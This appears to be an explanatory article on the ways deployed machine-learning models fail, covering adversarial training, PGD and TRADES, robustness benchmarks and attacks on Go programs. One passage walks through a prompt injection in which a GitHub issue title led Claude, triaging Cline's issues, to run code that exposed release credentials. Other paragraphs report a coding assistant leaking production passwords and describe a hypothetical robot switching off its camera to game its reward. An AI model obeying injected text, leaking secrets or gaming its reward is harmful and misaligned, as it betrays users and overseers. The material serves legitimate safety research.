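# Adversarial training and uncertainty estimation as safety research for deployed machine-learning systems

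## How deployed models fail

Adversarial training and uncertainty estimation are two families of methods for handling the mistakes of deployed machine-learning models. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model fails and then train the model on them. In uncertainty estimation, a model's answer comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, so that a person or another system can step in. Developers use both with image classifiers, models that predict medical risk, and language models. Some AI safety research agendas count both among the field's main problems. The kind of mistake determines what either method can do, so this section describes the mistakes first.

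### What training optimises

A machine-learning model is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers collect n examples, each an input x with its right answer y, and choose a loss function that scores how far f(x) lies from y. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the examples is small:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average is a proxy for the expected loss over the *training distribution*, which describes the possible inputs from the examples' source and how often each occurs. To check the result, developers keep some examples from the same source out of training and measure the error on them. A low error on these examples is good statistical evidence that the average error on further inputs from that source will also be low.

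A model's average loss on the training distribution is evidence only about its average performance on that distribution. Two models can agree on nearly every input in the distribution, and so have almost the same average loss, but disagree wildly outside it. Even inside the distribution, the average doesn't show where the errors fall. A medical model with a 1% error rate may make mistakes at random, or it may be wrong every time about one small group of patients.

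Deployed models fail in four ways. The inputs they receive may differ from those they were trained on. A case may belong to the training distribution but be too rare for the model to have learned to handle it. Someone may choose an input to make the model fail. Finally, a system may cause harm while behaving just as training shaped it to, without any unusual input or attack.

### Distribution shift

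*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. It can occur without anyone intending it, as when a hospital model built on one set of patients is used on others.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a health-record software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. They measured the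 area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, well below the developer's own figure. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, according to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

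Not all of that gap is distribution shift. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* by applying one definition of sepsis at four US health systems. The original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. Epic's second version, which each site had tuned on its own past patients, did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Since the second version is also a different type of model, the study cannot show how much of the gain came from local tuning. Even after tuning, one hospital system had to set its alert threshold at a score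 of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that patient mix explains part of this difference, because sepsis that begins on a ward is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. A harder caseload and an unfamiliar one can therefore have similar effects on measured performance. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 health-care organisations still used the original version.

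A model's inputs can also change while it stays at the same site. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, yet daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The hospital at Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

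### Rare cases

Even stop signs, which are very ordinary road objects, have a long tail of odd instances. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists tilted signs, half-hidden signs and signs on LED panels. It also lists signs that a driver should ignore: one printed on a shirt, one on an open gate and one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. All of these belong to the distribution of things that cars meet, but they are uncommon, and the paper notes that petabytes of driving data had not made models reliable on them.

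Training a model to perform well on average does little to prevent rare failures. Suppose a situation occurs once in 100,000 inputs and the model gets it wrong every time. This lowers its accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point, so training does almost nothing to correct the fault. A test set of 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of the situation, so testing will probably not reveal the fault either. Yet a service that handles a million inputs a day will fail this way about ten times a day. Average accuracy is the wrong measure if each of those failures is something as serious as a missed stop sign.

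When a model fails on something absent from its training data, developers often cannot tell whether the case was rare in the original distribution or is new because the distribution has shifted. The difference affects the remedy, because more data of the same kind, though possibly expensive to collect, will eventually include a rare case but may never include a new one.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

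In 2013 a group at Google, New York University and elsewhere found that they could make good image classifiers fail on almost any picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in its valid range

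"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes a search for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give it a chosen wrong label. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so the researchers approximated it. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the chosen label, and adjusted the weight to find a small change that still flipped the answer. This worked for every network and every sample they tried. When they made barely visible changes to a variety of photographs, AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled all of them "ostrich". The paper calls such inputs *adversarial examples*.

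The same experiments measure the gap between a model's *average-case* performance, on inputs as they come, and its *worst-case* performance, on the most damaging input an opponent can supply. One small network read handwritten digits with no errors on its training images. It still made none when the researchers added random noise of size 0.1 to those images, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them. When the researchers instead chose the changes by optimisation, changes of average size 0.058 caused errors on every image. Random testing around each image would have made the model look robust, because the failures lie in small regions that random sampling almost never hits, although a directed search finds them easily.

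Two further findings made adversarial examples a practical concern. First, they can transfer between models. Inputs built to fool one digit-reading model also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, and some even fooled a network trained on entirely separate data. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a substitute model. Second, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes small, worst-case changes to inputs that lead networks to give wrong answers with high confidence, so a person who relied on the confidence score would get no warning.

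How well a model withstands attack depends on what the attacker can do. A *threat model* states what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they have, and a claim that a model is robust means little without one. Szegedy and colleagues had full access to the network and could alter every pixel, so long as the total change stayed tiny. Much later research makes the same assumptions and sets a limit on the size of the change, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example through small changes to a natural input. Hendrycks and colleagues think the field focuses too heavily on this one case. Many attackers can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, which makes their job harder. Many others have no need to be subtle. A malicious program does not have to resemble a harmless one as long as the detector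 lets it through, and someone evading a copyright filter is free to rotate the picture. For deployed systems, it is more useful to define an adversarial example broadly, as an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a model makes a mistake on it.

Language models are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. A well-documented case involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an automated process in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, read every issue filed on the project's GitHub page and could run shell commands. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), an attacker could put instructions in an issue's title and get Claude to run code. The process had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache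 of stored files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, add malicious replacements, and wait for the nightly job to load them. That job had access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the vulnerability on 1 January 2026. Cline acted only when he made it public on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February someone used the credential that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, on users' machines. That version was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) cites the firm StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. It also quotes an outside researcher who rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation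 did not start its background service.

The evidence is weakest on how the unknown actor got the credential. Khan had tested the injection on a copy of the project, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the actor "reportedly" used the same method. The model's vulnerability to injection was also one fault among several. Rizwan compares the setup to giving every GitHub user shell access, and Cline responded by removing the process altogether.

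### Harm without confusion or attack

The fourth kind of failure comes from giving a system the wrong objective, and it can happen without an unfamiliar input or an adversary. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a system which maximises the wrong objective will do harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. Their running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. Even if it judges its situation correctly, it may knock over a vase in its way when its reward depends only on cleaning fast, or switch off its own camera when its reward depends on seeing no mess.

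Milder failures occur in ordinary office work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that an engineer had asked to review some software changes. The project's instructions pointed it to a file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. The account deserves some caution because it comes from NordLayer, whose own monitoring product found the leak. If it is right, the assistant leaked the passwords while doing its assigned task.

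Hendrycks and colleagues describe a related kind of failure that they call competent errors. For example, a digital assistant might use the credit card and the booking page correctly but buy a flight to the wrong city. The assistant's skill has carried over to a new situation but its aim has not, so this is a borderline case of distribution shift.

### A two-part goal

Amodei and colleagues consider a model trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p*. They want the model to often perform well on p*, and to reliably signal when it is performing badly so that the system can act conservatively or ask a human for help. They stress that developers usually have plenty of labelled data during training but little or none after deployment, so they can't simply measure the error rate in use and react to it.

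On unfamiliar inputs, a deployed model can give inaccurate answers, fail to indicate which answers are unreliable, or both. When inputs are too strange for accurate answers, a system could still give a high estimate of its own error. A model can also do well on new inputs while giving no usable sign of which answers to distrust. Amodei and colleagues worry most about systems that fail in both ways, which they had seen in their own work. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in the wrong answers. A medical classifier with the same defect would give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no one would flag the case for a doctor to look at.

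Adversarial training mainly serves the first part of the goal, for hostile inputs, and uncertainty estimation serves the second. Adversarial training fits the goal less closely because Amodei and colleagues framed the problem around a p* that merely differs from p₀. An attacker can study the model and then choose a p* that contains only inputs on which it fails.

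## How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, developers search for the change to each training example that would most increase the model's loss. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the changed example instead of the original.

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as one optimisation problem:

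minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, most of which are weights, the numbers a network multiplies its inputs by. As before, x is an input, y is its correct label and L is the loss. E is the average over the training distribution. The attacker adds δ to x, and δ has one number for each number in x. S is the set of changes the threat model permits.

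For images, researchers usually allow any δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, a condition written as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. A common test sets ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by at most 8. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

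The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, with δ varying and the weights fixed, while the outer minimisation is the developer's. A model that brings the whole expression close to zero resists nearly every permitted attack on typical inputs, including attacks not yet invented, because the maximum covers everything in S. That guarantee holds only if the developer can find the true maximum, which is easy for a linear model.

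### A linear example

Consider a classifier with 100 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label y, so it is positive when the answer is right. Suppose each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, with some of each, and the margin on one example is 0.5.

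An attacker may change each input by up to 0.06. The most damaging attack moves every input by the full 0.06, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that each move lowers the margin. Each move lowers it by 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006, and all 100 together lower it by 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, where 10 is the sum of the absolute weights. The margin falls from 0.5 to −0.1, and the answer flips.

Random changes of the same size do far less damage. If each input moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the margin typically shifts by only about 0.06, less than an eighth of the shift needed to flip the answer. This is why Szegedy and colleagues' directed search succeeded while random noise had almost no effect.

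The same reasoning works for any linear model with weights w:

worst-case margin = y(w · x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Goodfellow and colleagues write the amount subtracted as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For a given m, this amount grows in proportion to n, even though the change to each input stays just as small. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they applied the worst-case change with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

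Because the formula gives the inner maximum exactly, a developer can train directly on the worst-case margin. Each weight lowers that margin by ε times its size on every example, so it is worth keeping only if its input adds more than that on average. In the example above, each input adds 0.5/100 = 0.005 on average, but the attacker takes away 0.006. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because doubling them raises the clean margin to 1.0 and the damage to 1.2, which lowers the worst-case margin from −0.1 to −0.2.

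Redistributing the weight does help. Suppose one of the 100 inputs has a value of 0.5 in the direction of the right answer. A model with a weight of 1 on that input and 0 on the rest has the same clean margin of 0.5, but its absolute weights add up to 1 instead of 10. The attacker can now remove only 0.06, which leaves a margin of 0.44. Training against the worst case therefore shrinks the weights on weakly informative inputs and shifts the model towards inputs whose signal is larger than ε. If a problem has only weak signals, the model can become robust only by ignoring useful evidence, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

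This resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training instead subtracts this sum from the margin. Once an example has a comfortable margin, its loss is near zero and the subtraction hardly matters, whereas an L1 penalty applies however well the model is doing. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data.

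### Finding the worst change in a deep network

No such formula exists for a deep network, so developers approximate the maximum with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. One backward pass computes all the entries, using the same procedure that supplies gradients for the weights in ordinary training.

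Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which uses this gradient once. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and runs the backward pass to get the gradient. They then discard the size of each entry, keep its sign, and move each pixel value by the full ε in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a linear classifier, this gives exactly the worst-case change from the example above. For a deep network, it is a good approximation only if the loss changes at a nearly constant rate throughout the permitted range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation for deep networks, whose output was found to bend more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear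 example shows how many small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain deep networks, where a single step can miss the worst point.

Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on a mixture of clean and FGSM-perturbed digits. Networks trained with random noise of the same size had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. However, the 17.9% figure comes from testing the network against the same one-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation size ε is large, a network can overfit to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and have no resistance to a more thorough search for adversarial examples.

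Their more thorough search was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attacker starts from a random point within the permitted range around the original image. At each step, they move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and ε is 8, its value must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and α is 2, three upward steps would take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection would set the 109 back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 106. These corrections let PGD follow a curved loss, which FGSM approximates as linear.

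PGD may still miss the true maximum loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients would probably not find an example with a much higher loss. The experiment does not prove this, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

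### One training iteration and its cost

The outer problem is also difficult, because the worst δ changes whenever the weights do. If the loss is smooth and δ is the true maximum, Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, lets the developer hold δ fixed when computing the gradient with respect to the weights. A small step against that gradient then reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, because their losses have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

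One iteration of adversarial training therefore goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Shift each image to a random point within its permitted range.
3. Run PGD on each image for a fixed number of steps, often ten, without changing the weights.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and update them.

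The developer then discards the attacked images, because the next iteration needs new ones to match the new weights.

Almost all the extra computation comes from step 3. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure computation in forward passes, meaning single runs of the images through the network. An ordinary iteration takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. A PGD step takes about two, because its backward pass needs gradients only for the image. Ten PGD steps and a weight update therefore take about 23, nearly eight times as much computation as an ordinary iteration.

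By the same count, training with a single FGSM step takes only five, so researchers have tried to make one-step training work. The main obstacle is *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network stays accurate on clean images but loses robustness to stronger attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with plain FGSM at ε = 12/255 classified 80% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. Newer one-step methods can avoid this collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong one-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs, and a safeguard that prevented this in all four runs of a test. With the safeguard, a small network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% at ε = 8/255. The only better result in the comparison came from a multi-step method that needed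 several times as much computation.

### TRADES

The min-max objective contains only the loss on attacked images, and developers may want to control how much clean accuracy they give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the ways in which an attacked example can end up misclassified. Either the model got it wrong before the attack, or the model got it right but the example lay so close to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, that a permitted change could push it across. This gives an exact equation:

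robust error = natural error + boundary error

Reducing a classifier's errors on clean inputs (natural error) can increase its errors under attack (robust error), and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line whose correct label alternates between positive and negative in strips of width ε. A classifier that has learned every strip has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker who can move a point by ε can always carry it into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. This is no better than guessing on clean points, but it is the lowest robust error possible.

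Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

The left term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right term measures how far an attacker can move the model's output from its output on the clean image, so minimizing it pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples. The right term doesn't use the label y, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the terms. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a TRADES iteration with a ten-step attack takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, nine times as much as an ordinary training iteration.

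Zhang and colleagues varied the weight while training a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 and then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. At a weight of 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy 26.5%. Increasing the weight to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Increasing it to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5 points, to 81.7%, but raised robust accuracy by only 6, to 50.6%. On MNIST, increasing the weight over the same range lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, probably because digits are easier to classify.

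### More data and larger models

Researchers can only estimate robust accuracy by attacking a model, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces this problem by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, a large study found that AutoAttack gave more reliable results than the original publications in almost all cases. Mądry and colleagues had reported 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using 20 steps of PGD as the attack. The leaderboard lists 87.14% and 44.04%. The small drop in robust accuracy supports their claim that PGD comes close to the worst case for networks trained this way. The best TRADES model's robust accuracy fell somewhat more, from 56.6% to 53.08%.

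Later gains have come largely from training on more images than the 50,000 that CIFAR-10 supplies. RobustBench lists the same large network from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained with and without additional images from outside CIFAR-10. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%, so the tradeoff between the two is not fixed.

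Developers can also generate the additional images by training a generative model on the CIFAR-10 training set, then using it to produce as many labelled images as they like. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) describes training with 100 million such images. In its RobustBench entries, robust accuracy rose with model size, from 58.50% for a small network to 63.38% for a larger one and 66.10% for the largest, while clean accuracy rose by just over one percentage point.

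Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training does. A boundary that keeps every permitted change to each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the original images. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could make networks of that size accurate.

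The table gives RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results for some of the main steps. All use ε = 8/255, except that Zhang and colleagues used a very slightly smaller limit.

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Additional outside images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
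| 50 million generated images, better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 result still led the leaderboard in April 2026. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, has a higher AutoAttack score (75.28%), so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks it first. But RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and one of these lowered MeanSparse's score to 73.10%. Bunzel also finds that the ten models with the highest AutoAttack scores average about six points lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier.

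These figures depend heavily on the dataset and on ε. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench's best known robust accuracy is 42.66%. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD had a robust accuracy of 47% at ε = 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing.

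### The price of further gains

Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best robust classifier, which sorts tiny pictures into ten classes and still gets about a quarter of the attacked ones wrong. By the standard estimate they apply to language models, training Llama 7B took about 4 × 10²² operations, less than 40 times as many.

Some of the earlier spending was inefficient. From more than 200 training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted *scaling laws*, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. When the generated images are of perfect quality, one of the laws has the form

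loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constants A, B, α, β and E come from fitting the formula to the runs. Larger models shrink the first fraction and more images shrink the other, but neither affects E. The fit implied that developers should increase N and D at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder had too many parameters for its training budget. With the same budget, a model less than a third of its size and more training images, Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Reaching 73.71% took a larger budget.

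The same laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much compute developers use. Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This number is very rough because it extrapolates almost a billionfold beyond their largest run, based on one type of network and one dataset. Even so, it makes developers unlikely to close the gap by scaling up current methods alone.

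The predicted ceiling may be below 100% partly because some attacked images no longer show the object in their label. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object, and that some of these clearly showed a different one. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, the three human judges' average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the 727 images removed, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. This human benchmark is weak because it relies on three judges from the team that built the model, but their answers suggest that a change of 8/255 sometimes alters what a picture shows.

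## Where adversarial training falls short

On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained classifiers correctly classify nearly three quarters of attacked images if the attacker changes each colour value by at most 8/255, but real attackers don't have to stay within that limit.

### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied how far protection carries over to other kinds of change in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 networks on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and evaluated them on six attacks reserved for testing. One attack limits the sum of all the pixel changes. The others warp the image, alter it in the format that JPEG compression uses, or overlay fog, snow or a striped texture. An optimiser chooses the details of each attack, such as the brightness and angle of the snowflakes, to make the network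 fail.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the researchers scored each network's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training directly against the same attack. An ordinary network averaged 14.0 across the six attacks. Training against the usual attack, with a limit of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, raised the average to 42.3. Increasing the limit to 32 raised the score on the training attack from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average on the six unfamiliar attacks to 31.8, so a developer who tested only with the training attack would have picked the network that did worse on the unfamiliar attacks.

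Limiting the overall size of the change (its L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes) worked better than limiting the change to each value (the L∞ limit). The best network trained with the L2 limit averaged 50.7, though its clean accuracy was ten points below that of an ordinary network. Training against both kinds of change at once took twice the compute and reached only 50.9. Resistance improved substantially on every unfamiliar attack except fog, but on average the network got only about half the protection that dedicated training provides. Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations without an attacker. It raised the average of another network from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy.

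### Superhuman Go programs

People can disagree about whether an altered image still shows a horse. The board game Go avoids this problem because an attacker can only play legal moves and the rules determine who has won. Go programs also play far better than any human, and because they learn by playing against themselves, they have practised against an opponent from the start.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The attacker could predict KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added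 a rule against such passes and repeated the training.

The next attacker exploits a different weakness. It steers the game until KataGo has a large group of stones connected in a ring, which KataGo then fails to save from capture. Training this attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Human experts have learned to carry out the attack unaided, and the same attack works against several other superhuman programs.

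KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, and from December 2022 started a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions that contained the ring attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the resulting networks and tried two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training an attacker against the hardened KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. Convolutional networks evaluate a position by combining information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why KataGo misjudged large rings.

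Win rates depend on how far the program under attack searches ahead, so the table gives its *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Recent versions of KataGo are superhuman with about 64 visits or more, while the vision transformer needs about 32,768 to reach top human level.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
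| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on ring positions | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on more positions | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
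| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adjusted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each round of adversarial training worked against the attack used in that round. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, and in the nine-round experiment KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But new attackers kept finding variations on the ring that human players would find almost identical and no harder to defend against. One attacker found an unrelated exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the compute used to train the hardened KataGo.

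The defences did make attacks harder. That attacker's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as far, whereas the original attack on the undefended program still won most games at 10 million visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest that training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might protect against new ones too. Building that collection would be difficult, because finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them.

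### Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

In the linear example of the previous section, a model became robust by ignoring weak evidence. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that on some tasks every robust classifier must lose accuracy this way, however much data it learns from.

In their task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

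Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This has no real effect on the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. It is enough, though, to shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, so that their average points to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ,

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

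With a clean accuracy of 99%, δ is 1% and the limit is 0.95/0.05 × 1% = 19%.

Counting examples explains the limit. The strong feature is wrong in about 500 of 10,000 clean examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right, which requires following the weak features over the strong one. In the other 9,500 examples, where the strong feature is right, the attacker reverses the weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish these from the 500 clean examples in which the two kinds of feature disagreed, so it again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time. This is now a mistake, so it gets at most 1,900 of the 9,500 right. The original 500 cannot raise that total, because after the attack all their features point to the wrong label.

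A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. This robustness lowers clean accuracy by four points, which is worthwhile if attacks are common but brings no benefit if nobody attacks.

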